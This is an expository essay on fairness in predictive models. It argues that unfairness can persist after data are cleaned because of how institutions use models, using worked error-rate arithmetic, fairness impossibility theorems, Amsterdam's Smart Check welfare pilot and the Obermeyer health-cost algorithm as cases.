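# Why unfairness persists after the data are cleaned: bias from how a predictive model is used

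## What the argument claims and what counts as clean data

A predictive model is a statistical program that uses records of earlier cases to estimate something unknown about a person or place. Police use such models to plan patrols, lenders to screen applicants, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. When a model treats one group worse than another, people usually blame bad training data and try to fix the problem with better data. A rival explanation is that much of the unfairness comes from how an institution uses the model, which better data may not fix.

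A police department might forecast crime from its own incident log, in which every entry is true. Officers wrote many of those entries because they were on the street to see the offence. Commanders who follow the forecast therefore send officers back to the same streets, while streets with just as much crime but fewer patrols continue to get low forecasts.

### The stages of a prediction

Lending makes the stages easy to see and is the running example in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). The lender starts by choosing a target, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. It has no direct record of creditworthiness, so it uses a substitute, such as whether past borrowers repaid. It gathers records on those borrowers (income, occupation, debts) and fits a model to them. For each new applicant, the model produces a score, which the lender may group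 into bands such as low and high risk. A loan officer or an automatic rule turns the score into a decision. The decision affects what happens to the applicant, and whatever the lender then observes goes into the next batch of records.

Cleaning corrects faults in the records, and faults in the model and the score that come from those records. It does not correct faults in the choice of target, because a file of repayments with no errors still records only repayments. It also does not correct faults in the decision or in the decision's effect on the applicant. The new records are harder to classify because the lender can correct every entry in them, but its earlier decisions have already determined whose repayments they contain.

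Suresh and Guttag also write this chain in symbols. X and Y are the things the builders care about, such as an applicant's circumstances and creditworthiness. A sampling function s picks the people to study, and two measuring functions, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded stand-ins X′ and Y′. Training yields a function f that goes from X′ to Y′. A last function h takes f, a new case x and any outside information z, and gives the real decision:

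d = h(f, x, z)

Collecting more data changes how the population is sampled (s), and better measurement changes how features and labels are recorded (r and t). Neither changes how the model's output is used (h), which Suresh and Guttag regard as hard to repair by any means because it usually depends on institutions and human judgement.

### Four meanings of clean data

People who argue about clean data often mean different things by "clean", and a dataset can be clean in one sense but not in another.

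Sometimes "clean" means **accurate**, which is itself ambiguous. An arrest file may list every arrest correctly and still measure crime badly, because a heavily policed neighbourhood yields more arrests for the same number of offences. Suresh and Guttag class that as measurement bias, so anyone who takes "accurate" to mean "accurate about crime" can attribute the patrol example to bad data. The example counts against data cleaning only if "accurate" means that each entry is true of the event it records, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

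Even data that are accurate in the wider sense can produce a harmful model. Suresh and Guttag describe historical bias, which arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled" because the world is unequal. Their example is word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that programs learn from large collections of text. The embeddings link "nurse" with women because the texts do.

**Representative** data match the population on which the institution will use the model. Cleaning can work very well here, but two invented cases from Suresh and Guttag show that it depends on the problem. A medical researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. A colleague finds that a hiring model built from people's ratings of past candidates rates women poorly, adds many more women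 to the data, and sees no change. More data helped the medical model because it had lacked examples, but the hiring model's target was prejudiced, so adding women rated by the same people only added more of the same prejudice.

A third meaning is data **stripped** of protected traits, such as race or sex, and of their proxies, the recorded quantities that stand in for them. Proxies are much harder to remove than a race column, which can simply be deleted. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine*, gives the standard example of postcode, which can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* adds income, which in the United States correlates strongly with both zip code and ethnicity. A lender that removed everything correlated with ethnicity would have to remove income, and would lose much of its ability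 to predict repayment.

The last kind is **reweighted** data, in which the builders count records from a small group more heavily, or sample them more often, until the groups balance. This can conflict with representativeness. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. In a perfectly representative sample, 5% of the people are pregnant, and the model will probably serve them worse because it has few examples of them to learn from. Balancing the groups may fix that, but the dataset will no longer match the population.

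### Three measures of error

Whichever kind of cleaning the builders choose, they need a way to tell whether it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender scores 1,000 applicants and flags the risky ones.

| | Would miss payments | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged, here 100 of the 800 who would repay, or 12.5%. The **false discovery rate** is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, here 100 of 250, or 40%. The two error rates differ because they divide the same 100 people by different totals. Two groups can be equal on one of these measures and unequal on the other, so calling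 the model fair is unclear without specifying the measure.

### The data-centred view and Hooker's reply

The best-known dispute over the data-centred view began in June 2020, when a Twitter user entered a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into PULSE, a model that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Facebook, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network had learned from a photo collection of mainly white people, and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient later documented the exchange.

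Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." Others offered technical counterexamples, including El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who suggested training the system on the entire American population. With the same data, a training objective based on average error would make almost everyone come out looking white, while one based on median error might make more people come out looking Black.

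LeCun then denied having meant that data were the only cause of bias, and listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and "how it's deployed". He still argued that data were the main source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, and that the most efficient remedy is to equalise how often each category appears in training. So the most prominent spokesman for the data-centred view had already conceded that deployment can bias a system, and the open disagreement is about how much of the harm arises there.

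Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, disputes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects its dataset. She says design choices matter too, including how long the builders train the model and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model so that nobody can extract that record later. Suresh and Guttag cite work which found that this technique makes a model worse for small groups, which have few records to begin with. According to Arriagada-Bruneau's summary, Hooker also argues that repairing the data requires builders to know in advance which sensitive traits are behind the harm and to have complete and reliable labels for those traits, but builders rarely have both.

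Arriagada-Bruneau reports a study that seems to support Hooker. Its researchers used BERT, a language model, to build systems that recommend grants, and found a persistent bias against Black lead researchers even after two kinds of cleaning, balancing the data and removing explicit markers of identity. Balancing also lowered the value of the recommendations for Asian and Hispanic researchers.

All of this counts against the idea that bias comes only from data, but it has much less bearing on bias from how a model is used. Hooker recommends engineering remedies, partly because they are less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. Her argument does not cover a lender or a court that uses a well-designed model for a bad purpose.

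### Where the argument about use comes from

The idea that use can create bias is older than modern machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on algorithmic bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. For example, a ticket machine with instructions in one language excludes nobody in a town where everyone reads that language, but the same machine running the same code excludes some travellers at an international airport.

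Suresh and Guttag applied the idea to machine learning and called it deployment bias, which they define as a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people actually use it. Their example is criminal risk scores, which designers built to estimate how likely a person is to commit a future crime. Some courts have used these scores "off-label" to help decide the length of a sentence. A score can predict reoffending accurately and still be a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves.

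Computer scientists routinely treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the more radical claim that this habit defeats work on fairness, because "fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems" and a model is only one part of such a system. They name five traps that result from the habit.

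The framing trap matters most for clean data. Suppose a vendor guarantees that a court which uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity below some percentage. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. If a judge follows it only some of the time, the effective cut-offs change and the promised limit may no longer hold. If the judge overrides it more readily for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may not limit disparity at all. Correcting the training data would not prevent these failures, because the fault lies in h.

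Designers fall into the portability trap when they carry a repair from one setting to another. Some methods for making models fair assume that groups are basically alike with respect to the task, which may be reasonable in one setting and false in the next. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two court districts can differ too much for a system to transfer between them. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can settle what fairness means. In hiring, a false positive wastes an interview, while in criminal justice it can keep someone in jail, and we cannot use mathematics alone to decide which errors a society should equalise. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, social workers who receive a risk score for each child may start to think mainly about removal. The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best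 answer may involve no technology.

### An unsettled label

"Application bias" is a convenient name for unfairness that comes from how a model is used, but it is not an established term. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the Alan Turing Institute's workbook for civil servants, uses the phrase in the title of a group exercise, "Considering Application and Data Bias", but does not list it in its taxonomy of biases. The workbook does define "application fairness", which requires that a project's goals do not create or worsen inequity and are acceptable to the people affected. It gives the example of live facial recognition at public events, which communities with a history of heavy surveillance may reject however well it works. The nearest entry in the taxonomy is "implementation bias", which means using a system in ways its designers did not intend, as when an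 authority uses a system for spotting terrorists to target political opponents.

Other papers define this bias differently. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) uses the term "bias in usage", which includes applying a model to a population it was not built for. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the term "deployment bias" but requires only that making decisions based on predictions has harmful consequences. This definition covers the patrol forecast, while Suresh and Guttag's definition of deployment bias does not obviously do so, because the department uses its model exactly as the designers intended and there is no mismatch.

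### A weak and a strong version

Writers on this subject often switch between two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that cleaning the data is not enough. Cleaning often helps and sometimes removes the unfairness, as in the heart-attack example, but in many systems some will remain. LeCun's own list of causes is compatible with this claim, and so is everything Hooker says. Arriagada-Bruneau goes somewhat further and wants institutions to manage bias as a permanent condition instead of treating it as a defect to remove, but she still considers technical mitigation important.

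In its strong form, the argument is that no repair to the data or the model can remove the harm, so only changing or ending the use will. Partnership on AI's white paper *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* comes close to this position when it discusses risk scores for detention before trial. It suggests that holding people without bail because of statistical correlations, which may mean punishing them for traits outside their control, could be a greater harm than any bias in the predictions. It adds that gathering demographic data to fix the bias would probably make things worse by drawing attention to the part of the problem that looks solvable.

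If the strong version is stated as a general law, a single technical repair that removed the harm without changing the use would refute it, so its defenders do better to argue system by system. Their case is easier to make for pre-trial detention, because the objection to punishing people for what they cannot control would stand even if the scores contained no group bias. It is harder to make for loans and extra medical care, because most people who object to an unfair way of allocating them would accept a fair one, and whether a technical repair can provide that is an empirical question.

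## Unequal error rates when groups differ, and Amsterdam's welfare test

A model can make more mistakes about one group than another even if every record behind it is correct. The invented lender above had a false positive rate of 12.5%. Suppose it also scores 1,000 people from a poorer district, where 400 would miss payments instead of 200. As before, the model catches three-quarters of the people who would miss payments, and 40% of its flags are wrong. It therefore flags 500 people, 300 rightly and 200 wrongly. Since 600 people in the district would repay, the false positive rate is 200 in 600, or 33%. A reliable borrower from the poorer district is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from the original group.

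This happens because a higher base rate produces more flags, and so more wrong flags, while leaving fewer people for the wrong flags to fall on. An identity gives the exact relation. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, and TPR for the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the model flags:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

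The identity follows from counting the flags in a group of N people. There are FPR × (1 − p) × N wrong flags and TPR × p × N right ones. By definition, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also FDR / (1 − FDR). Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives the identity. The resulting FPR is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.125 for the lender's original applicants and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.333 for the poorer district.

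### What the theorems rule out

The identity became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They found that the score had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups.

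In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the identity to show that both sides could be right. If base rates differ, a yes-or-no model with equal false discovery rates cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a score that has equal false discovery rates and catches the same share of reoffenders in each group must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

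Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, separately proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. Balance for the negative class means that people without the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for people who have it.

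To prove this, let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not have the outcome, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1. In that case the left side is undefined and the predictions are perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

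Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies to human judgement as much as to software. It assumes that the scorer already knows the true share of positives among people with each combination of features, so correcting the records cannot avoid it. New kinds of information might help by bringing the model closer to perfect prediction, but predictions about human behaviour are rarely close to perfect.

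A particular gap in error rates could still reflect biased data, because the base rates come from records. The COMPAS data define recidivism as a new arrest or charge, so some of the difference between 51% and 39% could be measurement bias, which better data would reduce. The theorems limit what cleaning can fix only to the extent that the groups really differ in the outcome.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when base rates differ, features that hide group membership both overall and within each outcome class lose all their predictive power. Partial hiding is possible, but the loss of predictive power grows with the difference in base rates. They conclude that "unfairness thus originates in the data, not in the algorithm". This differs from the data-centred view because by "data" they mean the actual distributions of the two groups, whose differences would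 remain in an error-free file.

The harm from unequal error rates depends on how the prediction is used. Chouldechova considers a court that gives defendants with a high-risk label a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty for the label times the difference in false positive rates. With invented rates of 40% and 25%, a label that adds 100 days gives the group with the higher rate an average of 15 more days than the other group, and a label that adds 10 days gives it 1.5 more. The court can therefore shrink the gap by reducing the extra penalty, without changing the score or the data. If the label brings help instead of punishment, a higher false positive rate may even be an advantage.

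An institution may also be able to change the base rates. Fairness theorems normally treat these as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses a classifier to which people respond, for example by complying more when they expect a reward. The institution can then sometimes choose rewards that equalise the base rates, which removes the conflict. But if compliance is generally harder for one group, the institution must attach different stakes to the same classification for the two groups, which raises another fairness problem.

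### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model under unusually good conditions. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, so a wrong flag burdens an applicant even if the city eventually pays. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified.

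The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The data were clean in that sense, but a caseworker's prejudice could still have entered the target the model learned to predict. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it admitted that staff had some latitude in deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy".

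Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and asked for detailed results. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement. The top four rows below come from those totals, and the last two are calculated from them.

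| First Smart Check model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| True positive rate | about 59% | about 44% |

To get the base rate for non-Dutch applicants, divide the 17.68% of the whole group who received a wrong flag by the false positive rate of 43.88%. The answer, 40%, is the share who did not deserve investigation, which leaves 60% who did. The same steps give 47% for Dutch applicants. Putting the figures into the identity gives:

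- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44
- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Each group could therefore cite a correct statistic in a complaint. Much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. Even if the model had caught half of the true cases in each group, and 36% of its flags had been wrong in each, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 25%.

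The base rates may be unreliable, though, because they come from a set of applications in which staff had decided who was worth investigating, and those decisions may have been harsher on non-Dutch people. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, points out that measuring error rates requires reliable knowledge of the true outcome, which institutions often lack. In Amsterdam, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference between 60% and 47% was real.

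The city judged fairness by the fourth row of the table, the share of the whole group that gets a wrong flag. Equalising this share spreads needless investigations evenly across groups, but it does not equalise the risk to an honest applicant. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rates would have been about 37% for non-Dutch and 28% for Dutch applicants, because people who could be wrongly flagged made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

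### The repair by reweighting

On the city's measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers it was meant to replace were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

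To correct this, the team reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past applicants labelled investigation-worthy, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among applicants without that label, it did the opposite. This narrowed the difference in base rates within the training data, so features linked to nationality became less useful for predicting the label. The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

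Cleaning the data removed a large measured disparity, at least in testing, but some other gaps grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The identity depends on the base rates among the people on whom the city tested the model, and reweighting had changed only the base rates in the training data.

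Equalised figures can also hide a disparity if the labels are poor. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat otherwise similar applicants.

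The theorem rules out only satisfying all the measures at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates it by comparing the trade-off in Amsterdam to a game of "whack a mole" and describing it as mathematically guaranteed that less bias on one measure must mean more on another. Suppose a better model caught 80% of true cases in each group, with a false discovery rate of 20% in each. With Amsterdam's base rates, the false positive rates would be about 30% and 18%, a gap of 12 points instead of the original 18. The gaps in false discovery rate and true positive rate would disappear, and the gap in the share flagged would fall from 18 points to 13. The model would still not be equal on every measure, but none of these gaps would have grown.

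Without a better model, the city does face a trade-off if it insists on exact equality for some measures. Separate thresholds for each group can equalise error rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If both Amsterdam groups had a false positive rate of 33% and a true positive rate of 52%, the false discovery rates would be about 30% for non-Dutch and 42% for Dutch applicants, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12. The loss of accuracy may be modest, however, as it usually was in the research on criminal justice, education and housing programmes that the same work cites.

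Small differences in error rates are often acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used calculations and experiments on five real datasets to study what is possible when an institution tolerates gaps of a few percentage points. They found many models that nearly equalised false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of flags that were correct, even when base rates differed moderately. This was often easier when there were fewer places to allocate. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but that restriction becomes severe only as the tolerated gaps approach zero.

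The impossibility theorem does not rule out a model with small gaps between the groups at Amsterdam's base rates. A stricter model might flag about 26% of each group and catch 30% of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 35% of the Dutch ones. Its false discovery rates could be 32% and 37%, which would make its false positive rates about 21% and 18%. None of these rates would differ between the groups by more than five points. However, the city would miss about two-thirds of the applications that deserved investigation, and it might not have been able to build such a model from its 15 features.

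### The live pilot

The earlier tests had no consequences for applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city then used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, and staff acted on its flags. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the dates as April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

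This does not prove that the setting in which a model is used can make it unfair even after the data are cleaned, mainly because too much else changed at the same time. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled investigation-worthy, because the city had already chosen to investigate those people. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The model's score threshold of 0.56 did not suit such a different group.

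As a rough calculation, suppose that 7% of ordinary applicants deserved investigation and that the model kept the error rates from the Dutch column above. It would flag 27% of these applicants, and nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The real pilot went better, with the model's hit rate staying close to the caseworkers'. But an unrepresentative training file, which is an ordinary data fault, would explain the extra investigations, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed that part of the problem.

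The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Overcorrection is an obvious possible explanation for nationality, since the city had shifted the weights in favour of non-Western applicants. It is a poor explanation for gender, because the team had not reweighted by gender and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in the earlier tests. The same model was then biased against women in the next batch of applications. Different people may have applied, or staff may have judged live cases differently from test cases. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the new pattern matched the caseworkers' own.

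Chance may have contributed too. If, for example, half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance alone about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability would fall to about one in thirty. The 22% figure may reflect a real bias, but the pilot was too small to measure it reliably.

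The city also lacked a clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual process during the pilot, so the two could no longer be compared, although the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. To isolate the effect of the setting, the city could have randomly assigned incoming applications to the model or to caseworkers, then had investigators judge a sample from both groups without knowing what the model or the caseworkers had flagged.

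The pilot shows only that equal results in one test did not carry over to the next set of applicants, even in the same city and with the same model. This supports the weak version of the argument, that cleaning is not enough, but gives little support to the strong version. Better labels, a representative sample and a new threshold might have helped, but the city ended the project before trying them. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps another 12 months.

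Some opponents would have rejected the model even if that extra year had gone well. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, argued in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that officials should use people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next. Equal error rates would not resolve either objection. But cancelling the model left Amsterdam with a system that was also unfair. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and nobody had tried to correct their bias systematically.

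## Choosing what to predict: health costs in place of health needs

In Amsterdam, staff judgement may have distorted the label "investigation-worthy". A target can also mislead even when every record is accurate, because it measures something other than what the institution cares about. American health systems had this problem when they used forecasts of patients' medical bills to decide who needed extra care.

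High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a model to find the patients with the greatest future needs. No database records future needs, but insurance claims show what each patient cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost as a stand-in for need, while others openly aim to find expensive patients and reduce spending on them.

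### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic illnesses, and full treatment would cost $10,000 a year for each. Ann gets all of it. Beth works shifts and has no car, so she gets only 60% of it, and her insurer pays $6,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives Ann a score of 10,000 and Beth a score of 6,000. If the programme admits everyone above 8,000, Ann gets the extra nurse and Beth does not. Beth would need $13,333 of care a year to reach the cutoff, while Ann would need only $8,000.

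A patient who needs N dollars of care and receives a fraction a of it costs C = a × N. If two patients have the same C, the one with the lower a is sicker. Checking the bills for errors would not help Beth, because they are already correct. Adding more patients like her to the data would only make the model more reliable at predicting their low costs.

### What the hospital's records showed

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in a commercial score at a large academic hospital. They studied records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients. The score used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above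 the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The score therefore roughly met calibration, one of Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness conditions, but only when the outcome was cost. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

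The bias arises because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer hospital operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

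Counting who was selected would not have revealed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score might have seemed to favour them. But Black patients were also much sicker, with 58% more active chronic conditions on average than white patients, while their costs were only 12% higher.

### How much a new target changed

To estimate how many Black patients were left out because of the score, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

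A real model would be unlikely to reach the 46.5% benchmark, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which a model cannot know in advance. The simulation also brought in only Black patients from below the cutoff, although some white patients there were presumably sicker than some patients above it.

The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target and none with race as an input. They tested the models on held-back patient records. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

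| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays. Avoidable costs matter more to the budget because care programmes save money mainly by preventing crises, and they increase spending on services such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about saving money would therefore have had a good reason to stop predicting total costs.

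The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it could show that the ranking improved but not whether any patient received better care.

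### The manufacturer's reply

Government Technology, a news outlet, identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum, UnitedHealth's business services arm, responded that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading", saying cost was only one of many pieces of information customers should use to select patients.

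Optum in effect blamed the harm on how the hospital used the model. But the hospital's doctors also saw details from patients' records and had a large say in who joined the programme, and this barely changed the result. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking at random among people with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and that picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

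### What the case proves

The case is good evidence that clean data are not enough to prevent unfairness. The bills were accurate, the score did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A finance department could have used the same score to forecast next year's bills without treating anyone unfairly, but unfairness arose when hospitals used it to rank patients by need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, so ordinary quality control would probably have missed the problem.

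The case can also be seen as a data problem. Suresh and Guttag's scheme classifies a bad stand-in for need as measurement bias, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm". As in the patrol example, whether the data are at fault depends on what "accurate" means, which here could be accurate about bills or about illness.

In the manufacturer's test, changing only the prediction target removed most of the measured disparity, while the care programme and its purpose stayed the same. This is strong evidence against the claim that no repair to the data or the model can remove such harm. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the case in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and concluded that this kind of bias is fixable and preventable "at least in some circumstances".

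One of those circumstances is that somebody has recorded a better target. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results alongside its bills. A court that wants to predict crime usually has only arrests and convictions, with no record of offences the police never discovered.

A later critique, *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, accepts that the repair worked but notes that it did not change the unequal spending behind the problem. Beth gets a place in the programme with a better target, but she still has no car. The critique describes the repair's limits fairly, but this is a weak objection to making the repair, since the programme was meant to find the patients who needed help.

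### Changing the inputs instead

Obermeyer and colleagues' later guide for health organisations, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, warns that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses (quoted in Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). If the target is right, the guide says, race and postcode may even be useful inputs because they can improve the prediction.

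The choice of inputs can still affect the size of the bias. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the patients selected using the smaller model included more who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more who were Black.

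Removing information from a model can improve its predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. The one in the heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

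They also prove a general condition. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the recorded target, Z an input that the builders might drop, and X the remaining inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z makes its predictions of Y at least as good whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

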